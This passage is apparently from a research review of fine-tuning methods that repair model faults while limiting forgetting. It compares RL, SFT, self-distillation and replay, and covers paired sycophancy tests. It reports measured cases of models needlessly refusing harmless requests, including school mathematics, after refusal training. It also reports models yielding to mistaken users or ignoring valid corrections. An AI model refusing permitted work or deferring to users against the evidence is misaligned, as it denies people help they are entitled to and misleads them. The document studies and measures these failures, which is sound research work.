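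The researchers ran each method about 500 times and plotted forgetting against KL(reference‖new), measured on the digit pictures. The results for reinforcement learning and both SFT sets fell on a single curve, which explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. KL(new‖reference) explained 93 per cent. The size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, explained only 58 per cent.

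They also calculated ideal labels for each picture, choosing the labels closest to the original network's output among those that are always right. These "oracle" labels give wrong digits zero probability and scale up the probabilities of the right ones in their old proportions. SFT on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

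The oracle labels are the best evidence in the study that the training answers matter, because using them changes the answers but not the training method. However, they exist only for the digits, because nobody can list every right answer to a chemistry question along with its probability.

In the language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. That is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it can't rule out real differences between tasks or methods. They also say they don't know why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities. In the digit network, the training steps that changed the digit outputs most also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing, which is one clue.

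### Why a model's own answers stay close

Suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the model samples answers and the training program discards the wrong ones, five sixths of the remaining answers will be A and one sixth will be B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the lowest KL(new‖reference) of any that contains only right answers. Here the KL is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. A teacher who always answers B is also right every time, but a model trained to match that teacher would have a KL of ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

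Reinforcement learning repeats this filtering with each new version of the model. The proof shows that, under idealised conditions, this process ends at the closest model that is always right. The researchers say that real networks don't meet those conditions. The proof also concerns KL(new‖reference), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference‖new).

Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, also makes wrong answers less likely, which may be why it protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this explanation to Lai and colleagues, who had also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Shenfeld's group tested the explanation on the chemistry task with two more methods. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, which contrasted correct answers with wrong ones from an outside model, caused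 about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from wrong answers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect old abilities in this test, which covered one task and one model.

Chen and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' explanation differently, saying that it credits the advantage estimate, which scales each answer's influence by how its reward compares with the other answers' rewards. They tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without such an estimate. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little. The largest loss on other tasks was 7.7 points, for an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained to follow instructions. The same model lost 3.4 points with GRPO and 27.8 with SFT.

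### Fresh answers and stale ones

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models. The table shows results for the two larger ones. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, both in points. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers for SFT.

| Trained task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
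|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, which may explain some of the extra forgetting it caused. But on the puzzles, SFT improved performance less than GRPO and still caused far more forgetting.

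These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the on-policy answers rather than the penalty.

They then returned to likelihood training and varied when the model wrote its answers. When the original model wrote five answers to each prompt before training and they kept only the correct ones, two passes over these answers still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing, and it did about as well on the new task as it had with the larger model's answers, or better.

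The first method's failure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that no always-correct answers are closer to the original model than its own correct ones, yet training on those did serious damage. A likely reason is that five written answers are a tiny sample of what the model might have said. Training on them repeatedly makes those particular sentences too probable, and drawing new samples at each pass would correct some of this. A few hundred labels, by contrast, can represent an even spread over five digits quite well.

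The measured divergences fit this explanation. After learning to follow instructions, the smallest Llama model had a KL(reference‖new) of 52 when trained on its own stale answers, 61 when trained on the larger model's answers, and 2.6 when trained with GRPO. Choosing answers close to the model's own is therefore not enough if training then moves the model far from the reference.

With stale answers, lowering the learning rate tenfold also reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same performance on the new task even after ten passes.

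### Does divergence predict forgetting in general?

Chen and colleagues tested whether KL on the new prompts reliably predicts forgetting, which would let a developer monitor a repair without testing every old ability. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task on their two smaller models, the correlation was only 0.52. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in each case, but between the two kinds of SFT, lower divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. For example, when the smaller Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, it lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 with its own stale answers, and 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 with the larger model's answers.

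Some of this weakness comes from pooling the tasks. Divergences reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 49 on general knowledge, probably because the puzzle answers were longer. The smaller Llama model had a divergence of 71 after GRPO training on the puzzles and lost nothing. No single divergence value is safe for all tasks, even if divergence ranks the runs correctly within one task.

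*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the prediction on models that learned facts from documents. The documents came from two collections, one of 5,000 invented news stories and one of 3,226 biomedical texts. The table shows the correlation between KL on the training text and forgetting. If the prediction is right, the values should be positive.

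| Model | Training text | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The researchers caution that each correlation is based on only six points. With so few points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and none of the eight does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, so there was less for any measure to predict. The negative correlations are a reason not to assume the relationship always holds, but they don't refute it.

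The same study had the original model rephrase every document to bring the training text closer to the model's own writing, but this did not reliably help. Qwen3-8B scored 85.5 for following instructions before training, 75.5 after training on the original news stories, and 49.9 after training on its own rephrasings of them. The rephrasings used the model's wording, but their facts still came from the documents, and the model wrote them all before training began.

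Fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, the abilities that had improved most in the models' later stages of training. The correlation between how much an ability had improved in those stages and how much it declined after fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Much of the behaviour that a repair should preserve, such as refusing dangerous requests, also comes from these later stages and may be just as easily damaged.

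### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting altogether. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on five recent tasks in sequence. The tasks included navigation, medical questions and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 4 billion weights. GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO.

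| Method | Each task, just after learning it | All five tasks, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

GRPO lost 11 points and GSPO 14, while SFT lost 22. The original model averaged 59.5 on a separate set of general benchmarks, compared with 53.1 after GRPO, 50.9 after GSPO and 44.9 after SFT. These results support the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they contradict the idea that it causes none.

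Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on new prompts can stand in for divergence on old ones only when the prompts are similar. This would explain why the correlation varies between datasets. They also write that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the KL penalty for the protection, although Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one. In Luo and colleagues' own experiments, the penalty always slowed learning. It raised the final accuracy of the model in the table, but not consistently across the three model sizes.

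### Limits of self-distillation

In on-policy self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The student copy writes an answer. The teacher copy is given that answer along with extra information, such as feedback or a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. As in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, but it gets a training signal at each token instead of a single score for the whole answer.

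*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, learned in that order. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned faster at first. After the first stage it scored 56.4 per cent in mathematics, against 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 for the original model. By the end its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9, compared with 48.9 before any training. When the teacher gradually followed the student, SDPO's scores fell to near zero after the third task and stayed there. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

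Both methods trained on the model's own answers, so training on-policy can't be enough to prevent forgetting. A single correctness score for each answer leaves the model free to keep its usual wording. Self-distillation sets a target for every token, so it can also teach the student the teacher's formatting habits and mistakes. If the teacher is then updated to follow the student, those habits reinforce themselves. Wang and colleagues improved the unstable version by updating the teacher only every ten steps, which raised its competition mathematics score after training on mathematics alone from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent.

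Self-distillation has worked better for learning from documents. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave a frozen teacher the first part of a document and trained a student, which didn't see that part, to match the teacher's predictions of the next sentence. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, choosing learning rates that limited the drop in score to about five points on each of three general tests. On the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 44.2 per cent of questions about the new facts after self-distillation and 36.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods gave similar scores on general tests, except in programming, where self-distillation scored lower. The experiment used a single round of training, so it couldn't show the decline that Wang and colleagues found over several rounds.

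### Replaying the model's own answers

A developer can also put the model's own answers into the replay data and leave the likelihood loss unchanged. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this with models that learned eight tasks in sequence. After each task, the current model answered prompts from all earlier tasks. The researchers used a scoring program to select the best answers and mixed them into the data for the next task.

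With replay equal to 1 per cent of the new data, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.3 points. It fell by 4.3 points with ordinary replay of the original answers and by 13.9 with no replay. With SDFT, a form of self-distillation, it fell by only 1.0 point, but the model did not learn to summarise meetings well.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 62.6 for ordinary replay and 65.5 for the new method. Overall accuracy should be the mean of the eight task scores, but those means are 65.5 and 66.1, a much smaller gap. With ordinary replay, Qwen3-8B also scores exactly 0.40 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on six of the eight tasks, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. The results are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

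One comparison tested whether the source of the answers was enough to limit the loss. With replay at 10 per cent, the loss was 0.7 points with the highest-scoring answers and 3.5 with the lowest-scoring answers from the same model. Ordinary replay led to a loss of 1.4. The abstract presents this as proof that the on-policy source is what limits the loss, but the body calls the filter decisive. The result better supports the body's claim, since both sets of answers came from the same model and differed only in quality.

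The method could suit repair because it can preserve old behaviour for which no training data exist. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop yielding to mistaken objections but keep accepting correct ones. The developer could collect the unrepaired model's replies to correct objections and replay those in which it accepts the correction. Someone would have to judge the replies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the model's own confidence, but this kept wrong answers that the model was confident in, and the final score on one set of arithmetic problems was 59.6, against 65.0 with ordinary replay. In a repair, scoring by confidence could put the fault back into the training data.

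### Weakening the loss on confident disagreements

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside answers but reduces the influence of some of their tokens. The researchers found that outside answers contain many "confident conflicts", which are tokens that the model considers very unlikely at points where it is confident of another token. The model's own answers contain few of them. When the researchers left these tokens out of training, most of the forgetting disappeared.

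Their method multiplies the loss on each token by the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty at that position. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The method computes this over the 20 most likely tokens and divides by ln 20, so the weight runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when all 20 are equally likely.

Suppose the training answer contains "wrong" at a position where the model gives "right" a probability of 0.99 and "wrong" 0.01. The ordinary loss is 4.61. The entropy is 0.056 and the weight about 0.019, so the weighted loss is only 0.09. At another position, the model gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each. The ordinary loss there is 3.00, and the weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The weighting therefore removes almost all of the loss from the confident disagreement, which was the larger of the two.

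The method of Lin and colleagues reduces the loss on every unlikely token, whereas entropy weighting still lets the model learn an unlikely token if the model was uncertain.

The table shows averages over three runs after training on mathematics answers from a much larger model. The general score combines tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | SFT + KL penalty | Entropy-adaptive |
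|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM4 9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| GLM4 9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |

The 32-billion-weight model is the most informative case because it had the most to learn. Entropy weighting kept nearly all of the model's improvement in mathematics and removed about two thirds of the forgetting. On GLM4 it removed only about a third. Entropy weighting also reduced forgetting when the researchers trained models on medical questions and tool use.

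Dropping tokens altogether worked less well. When Diao and colleagues removed the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smallest model's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its starting score. The model therefore needed some of the tokens on which it was confident to learn the task.

### When the confident answer is the fault

Diao and colleagues warn that their method suits adding knowledge, not overturning a belief. It treats the model's confidence as a sign that the old answer is worth keeping, so it also protects confident errors, which may be exactly what the developer wants a repair to remove. If a model almost always opens its reply to an objection with "You're right", the token that should replace "right" is a confident conflict, and entropy weighting would nearly cancel its loss. The weight never reaches zero, so the repair might still make progress, but slowly at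 first.

On-policy answers have a related difficulty, because the model has to produce a good answer before it can train on one. With five attempts per prompt, a model that stands firm a third of the time will give at least one good answer on 87 per cent of prompts. A model that stands firm once in a hundred attempts will give one on only 5 per cent, and would need 299 attempts at a prompt for a 95 per cent chance of a good answer. Prompts without a good answer drop out of the training data, and they tend to be the ones where the fault is worst.

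A developer could make good answers more common by telling the model to check the facts before conceding, collecting its replies, and training it to give them without the instruction. The replies would then be in the model's own style, but this works only if the model can behave well when told to. If the answers come from outside the model, a developer could apply the full loss to the few tokens that contain the correction and entropy weighting to the rest. Diao and colleagues did not try this combination, which would require someone to mark those few tokens.

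## Paired tests for over-correction

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on a test of whether it gives in to mistaken users, but it also keeps every wrong answer when a user corrects it. To tell a good repair from this over-correction, a tester has to measure both the fault and the similar behaviour that the repair should preserve.

Suppose in half of a test's conversations the model is right and the user pushes it towards a wrong answer, and in the other half the model is wrong and the user offers the right one. A model that never changes its answer scores 100 per cent on the first half and 0 on the second, while one that always accepts the user's answer scores the reverse. Both average 50 per cent, so a model can average more than that only if it can tell the two situations apart.

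*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows how a one-sided test can mistake a model's preference for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a user's opinion on each of 25 topics, and then with the opposite opinion. The model was sycophantic about cats and dogs, agreeing both with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. It agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the reverse claim, so it had a preference.

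Buchan then made the model less agreeable by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it ran, a method called steering that does not change the weights. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", fell by 14 per cent from a similar starting rate. A test with only false statements would not have shown this loss, because the model already rejected almost all of them.

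*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions. It measures how well an assistant withstands doubt, appeals to authority and wrong suggestions, and whether it accepts correct suggestions. Among the seven assistants Sinha tested, being willing to change an answer did not guarantee changing it in the right cases.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

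*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired test to evaluate repairs made by training. Each model first answers a question. If its answer is right, the user proposes a particular wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. If its answer is wrong, the next message contains evidence for the right one, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects.

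The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), claims to judge true or false (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Before any repair, three of the models yielded on average in 50 to 74 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 17 per cent. The models updated on average in 54 to 64 per cent of cases when the evidence came in a reference note, and in 40 to 56 per cent when the same evidence came from the user.

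The main repairs used DPO with LoRA. One set of training pairs taught the model to keep a right answer under pressure, another taught it to update on evidence, and joint training used both sets.

The largest trade-off came from training Llama-3.1-8B against pressure alone. On EX-FEVER, the repaired model yielded to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also updated 53.7 points less often from a note and 48.9 points less often from a user. On the questions used to build the training data, the original model had yielded 91 per cent of the time and had updated 80 per cent of the time from a note and 56 per cent from a user. If the original model's rates on the test questions were similar, the repaired model still yielded to pressure alone in more than half of cases but accepted a user's evidence in fewer than one in ten.

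The other test sets show that this result was extreme. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Each cell lists the changes in yielding, updating from a note, and updating from a user, in that order. A good repair lowers the first number without lowering the other two.

| Test set | DPO, pressure only | DPO, joint | SFT, pressure only | SFT, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
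| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 | −34.4 / −1.7 / −1.8 | −33.4 / +9.0 / +3.7 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 | −29.7 / +1.3 / +0.7 | −22.9 / +5.7 / +6.4 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 | −10.5 / −9.5 / −9.9 | −5.1 / −2.8 / +1.5 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 | +5.5 / +1.1 / −6.0 | +6.7 / +3.6 / −7.2 |

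Across all four models and test sets, DPO against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those 12 at least one updating rate fell. This count includes very small changes. The TruthfulQA test has only about 120 questions, so the 3-point fall in the table amounts to about two of them. In six of the nine cases, an updating rate fell by more than 5 points. Yielding rose by between 4.5 and 17.4 points in the other four of the 16 cases, all from Qwen3-8B, which had seldom yielded before the training.

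Joint training with DPO improved all three rates in 9 of 16 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B it removed the damage on EX-FEVER and kept most of the reduction in yielding, but on AQuA the model became more likely to yield. The joint data for this model were unbalanced, with 336 pairs about pressure and 875 about evidence, and Ma and colleagues did not test other proportions.

### The same repair with supervised fine-tuning

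The two right-hand columns of the table come from an appendix in which Ma and colleagues repeated the training with SFT on the preferred answers. They dropped the rejected answers and the reference model but kept the LoRA settings, so this is the part of their study closest to plain continued training. SFT against pressure reduced yielding in 13 of 16 cases, again with nine trade-offs.

Joint SFT, like joint DPO, improved all three rates in 9 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues list six of the other seven as trade-offs. They exclude the seventh, Llama-3.2-3B on algebra, because their rule requires at least one rate to improve and all three got worse.

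These results show no sign that DPO's comparison with the reference model protects the old behaviour. On EX-FEVER, DPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's updating far more than SFT did, though it also reduced yielding more.

Some of the damage may be ordinary forgetting. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers on EX-FEVER fell by 14 points after SFT against pressure and by 7 after DPO. A drop in accuracy also changes which questions count towards each rate, since the yielding rate covers only right first answers and the updating rate only wrong ones. A control model trained on unrelated answers would have shown how much of the fall in updating came from training the model to resist pressure.

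### Users who are right but give no evidence

An earlier test, in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer without giving any support for it and added, "I am not sure". For each method, the first percentage in the table is how often the model answered correctly when a question contained the user's mistake, and the second is how often it accepted a valid correction.

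| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4.2 / 75.2 | 9.3 / 60.9 | 7.5 / 73.3 |
| SFT against sycophancy | 20.1 / 35.2 | 23.8 / 27.4 | 21.6 / 46.7 |
| GRPO | 28.0 / 47.8 | 31.4 / 35.9 | 37.0 / 50.2 |
| SMART | 48.4 / 72.1 | 42.6 / 64.8 | 50.3 / 79.6 |

SMART is the method that Beigi and colleagues propose. It searches for useful chains of reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning that rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. (Its 48.4 for Llama 2 may be a misprint, since the gain printed beside it implies 38.4.)

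The models trained with SFT accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of valid corrections. The comparison has no acceptance rate for the untrained models, so it doesn't show how far the training caused these low rates. The prompted models, which had no extra training, accepted 61 to 75 per cent, but their low scores on misleading questions show that they also accepted nearly everything else.

Rejecting such a correction may not be a fault. The user gives no reason and admits to being unsure, so a model that sensibly ignores unsupported claims will fail the test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, since the model can't know in advance which answer is right. By that standard, a model that ignores the evidence in Ma and colleagues' test is more clearly at fault than one that ignores a hesitant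 user. A developer could still reasonably want the model to rethink an answer that a user doubts.

### Shared neurons and attention heads

To find out why the two behaviours change together, Ma and colleagues examined the models' neurons (the single units of the feed-forward layers) and attention heads (the parallel units of the attention layers). For each unit, they multiplied the change in its activation when the second message arrived by the slope of log(P(right answer)/P(wrong answer)) with respect to that activation. The product estimates how far the unit moved the model towards one answer or the other.

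They ranked the neurons and heads twice, once for pressure on right answers and once for evidence on wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the two lists of the top 50 neurons had 32 to 45 entries in common, depending on the model, and the lists of heads had 26 to 35. Across all the test sets, the neuron lists overlapped by 38 to 90 per cent, compared with less than 0.03 per cent for two random lists.

The units do affect the answers. On PopQA, Ma and colleagues copied the activations of the top 5,000 units from a run with the second message into a run without it. This reproduced 63 to 85 per cent of the message's effect, while copying random units did almost nothing. They say this confirms that the units take part in each behaviour separately, but not that the behaviours share a mechanism.

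Random lists are also a weak comparison. Both rankings come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so both could include units that respond to any follow-up or help choose between answers to any question. A control with a neutral message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show how much overlap to expect anyway.

The average changes in activation also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Such figures may be unreliable. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) withdrew a cosine of 0.785 between related directions in another model because randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. Ma and colleagues computed their directions differently, so the same problem may not affect their results, but they report no comparison with shuffled labels.

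### Deference to users and to reliable sources

Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence of a link, because they changed one behaviour and measured the other. They first compared how often models adopted a claim from the user and the same claim from a reliable source (an expert, a textbook or a software tool). In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of claims from users and 27 per cent from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent, so the model that deferred less to users was also much harder to correct.

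The two rates also moved together within a single model. System prompts that warned only about deferring to the user made models less responsive to reliable sources as well, and so did steering. The correlation between the drops in the two rates was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two open models.

Next, they set 1,000 weights to zero in each of the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose weights whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely, and protected those that mattered most for neutral questions and instructions. None of the examples they used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source. The models became less sycophantic, even with new questions and wording, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on other tasks barely changed.

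When Shapira and colleagues chose the weights using examples of reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy reselected 70 to 85 per cent of them. The two behaviours therefore rely only partly on the same weights. The models could also already distinguish users from reliable sources. When the two gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the reliable source more often.

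None of these experiments trained the models further. They show that suppressing deference to users tends to reduce useful updating, but training on examples of both might still separate the two.

### How much room the model has to reply

The apparent trade-off may depend on how many tokens the model can generate before its final answer. Lee asked four models with up to 8 billion weights multiple-choice questions, then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and capped their replies at limits ranging from 96 to 1,024 tokens. With a 96-token limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With a 1,024-token limit, it abandoned 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent.

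If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B started at about 66 per cent accuracy, so the short replies gained 4.2 points from corrections and lost 5.5 from abandoned correct answers, a net loss of 1.3. The long replies gained 14.7 points and lost 9.0, a net gain of 5.7. Counting only abandoned answers would have made the long replies look worse than the short ones.

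Lee also tested whether correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one share an internal signal. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. The classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but when replies were long it added nothing to a prediction based on the model's confidence. Lee concludes that the tension between resisting pressure and accepting correction is partly an artefact of cutting the reasoning short.

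This is a good reason to allow full replies in a paired test, but it doesn't show that repairs are harmless when replies are long. Lee did no repair training, and ran most of the steering experiments without letting the model reason. In one of them, steering reduced abandoned answers from 6.1 per cent to none and corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. A model trained to stand firm might recover its ability to update if it could reason for longer. Training on short, firm replies might also teach the model to stop reasoning sooner.

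### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests raises a similar problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the harmless parts of the training prompts. A request for help to "create a fake testimonial video" has a harmful purpose, but asking for help and making a video are both harmless. If every such prompt in the training data is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse in response to any of these cues.

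To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful purpose from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet became instructions for opening one legally. A version of Llama 3 8B without its usual safety training refused 4 per cent of these harmless prompts. After SFT on harmful prompts with refusals, it refused all the harmless ones. When the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the model still refused 71 per cent. This fell to 45 per cent when the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to share fewer details with the originals.

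To fix this, they trained on the harmless versions with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, for both SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. All figures are percentages for the Llama model.

| Test | Untrained | SFT, ordinary | SFT, matched | RL, ordinary | RL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
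| School mathematics refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

The matched prompts reduced needless refusals on every test, but the model also answered more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the baseline level, but after SFT this model refused more than the untrained one on every harmless test they report. Shared cues do not easily explain the 95.8 per cent refusal rate for mathematics, since a school arithmetic problem has little in common with a harmful request. Something else in that training run may have made the model refuse almost everything.

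Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found the same spread of refusal in models that already had safety training. They trained two Llama models on the models' own safe replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide a harmful request inside a role-play or similar device. On a standard test, the jailbreak success rate fell from 11.5 per cent to 2–3 per cent for the 8-billion-weight model and from 20.1 per cent to about 1 per cent for the 3-billion-weight model. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts written like jailbreaks rose from 14–22 per cent to 74–94 per cent.

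A control model given the same amount of training on plain harmless prompts refused at most 10 points more than the original, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. The models had written the training replies themselves, so training on familiar wording did not prevent over-correction.

Gupta and colleagues then alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, each paired with a helpful reply. The refusal rate on other look-alikes fell to 30–51 per cent for the larger model and 52–72 per cent for the smaller one, still well above the starting rates. The jailbreak success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on the main test. On another test, 4.4 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded against one version of the larger model, compared with 3.2 per cent before any repair.

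The choice of jailbreaks for training also affected the balance between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless look-alikes. The researchers had ranked the jailbreaks by how often each succeeded against the model. When the larger model trained on the most successful half together with look-alikes, 5.1 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded and it refused 49 per cent of harmless look-alikes on the main test. When it trained on a random half instead, 7.9 per cent succeeded and it refused 30 per cent.

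### Toxicity and writing by or about minorities

Researchers working on toxic language found this kind of damage several years earlier. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared how detoxification methods, including DAPT on non-toxic text, affected different kinds of harmless text. Perplexity rose more on African-American English than on English associated with white speakers, and performance also worsened on text that mentioned minority identities. They traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which dialect and identity words often occur alongside abuse.

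Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) likewise found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer when it still marked text as toxic, so some of the later reductions in the toxicity score may have come from removing harmless text.

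Later repair studies have not always kept this comparison. Imtiaz and colleagues, and Li and Wang, measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and novels, which mixes all groups and dialects. Hsu and colleagues protected neutral prompts on subjects such as the weather, but these can't show whether the repaired model still writes normally about the people described in the toxic prompts. Testing that would require harmless prompts about the same people.

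### Why a penalty on ordinary text may not help

A small example shows how a KL penalty on ordinary text, like the one Imtiaz and colleagues used, can leave over-correction untouched. Suppose the probability that a model changes its answer is

P(change) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = a × objection + b × evidence,

where "objection" is 1 if the user objects and 0 otherwise, and "evidence" is 1 if the user gives evidence. At the start, a = 2 and b = 0, so the model changes its answer 88 per cent of the time whenever a user objects, with or without evidence.

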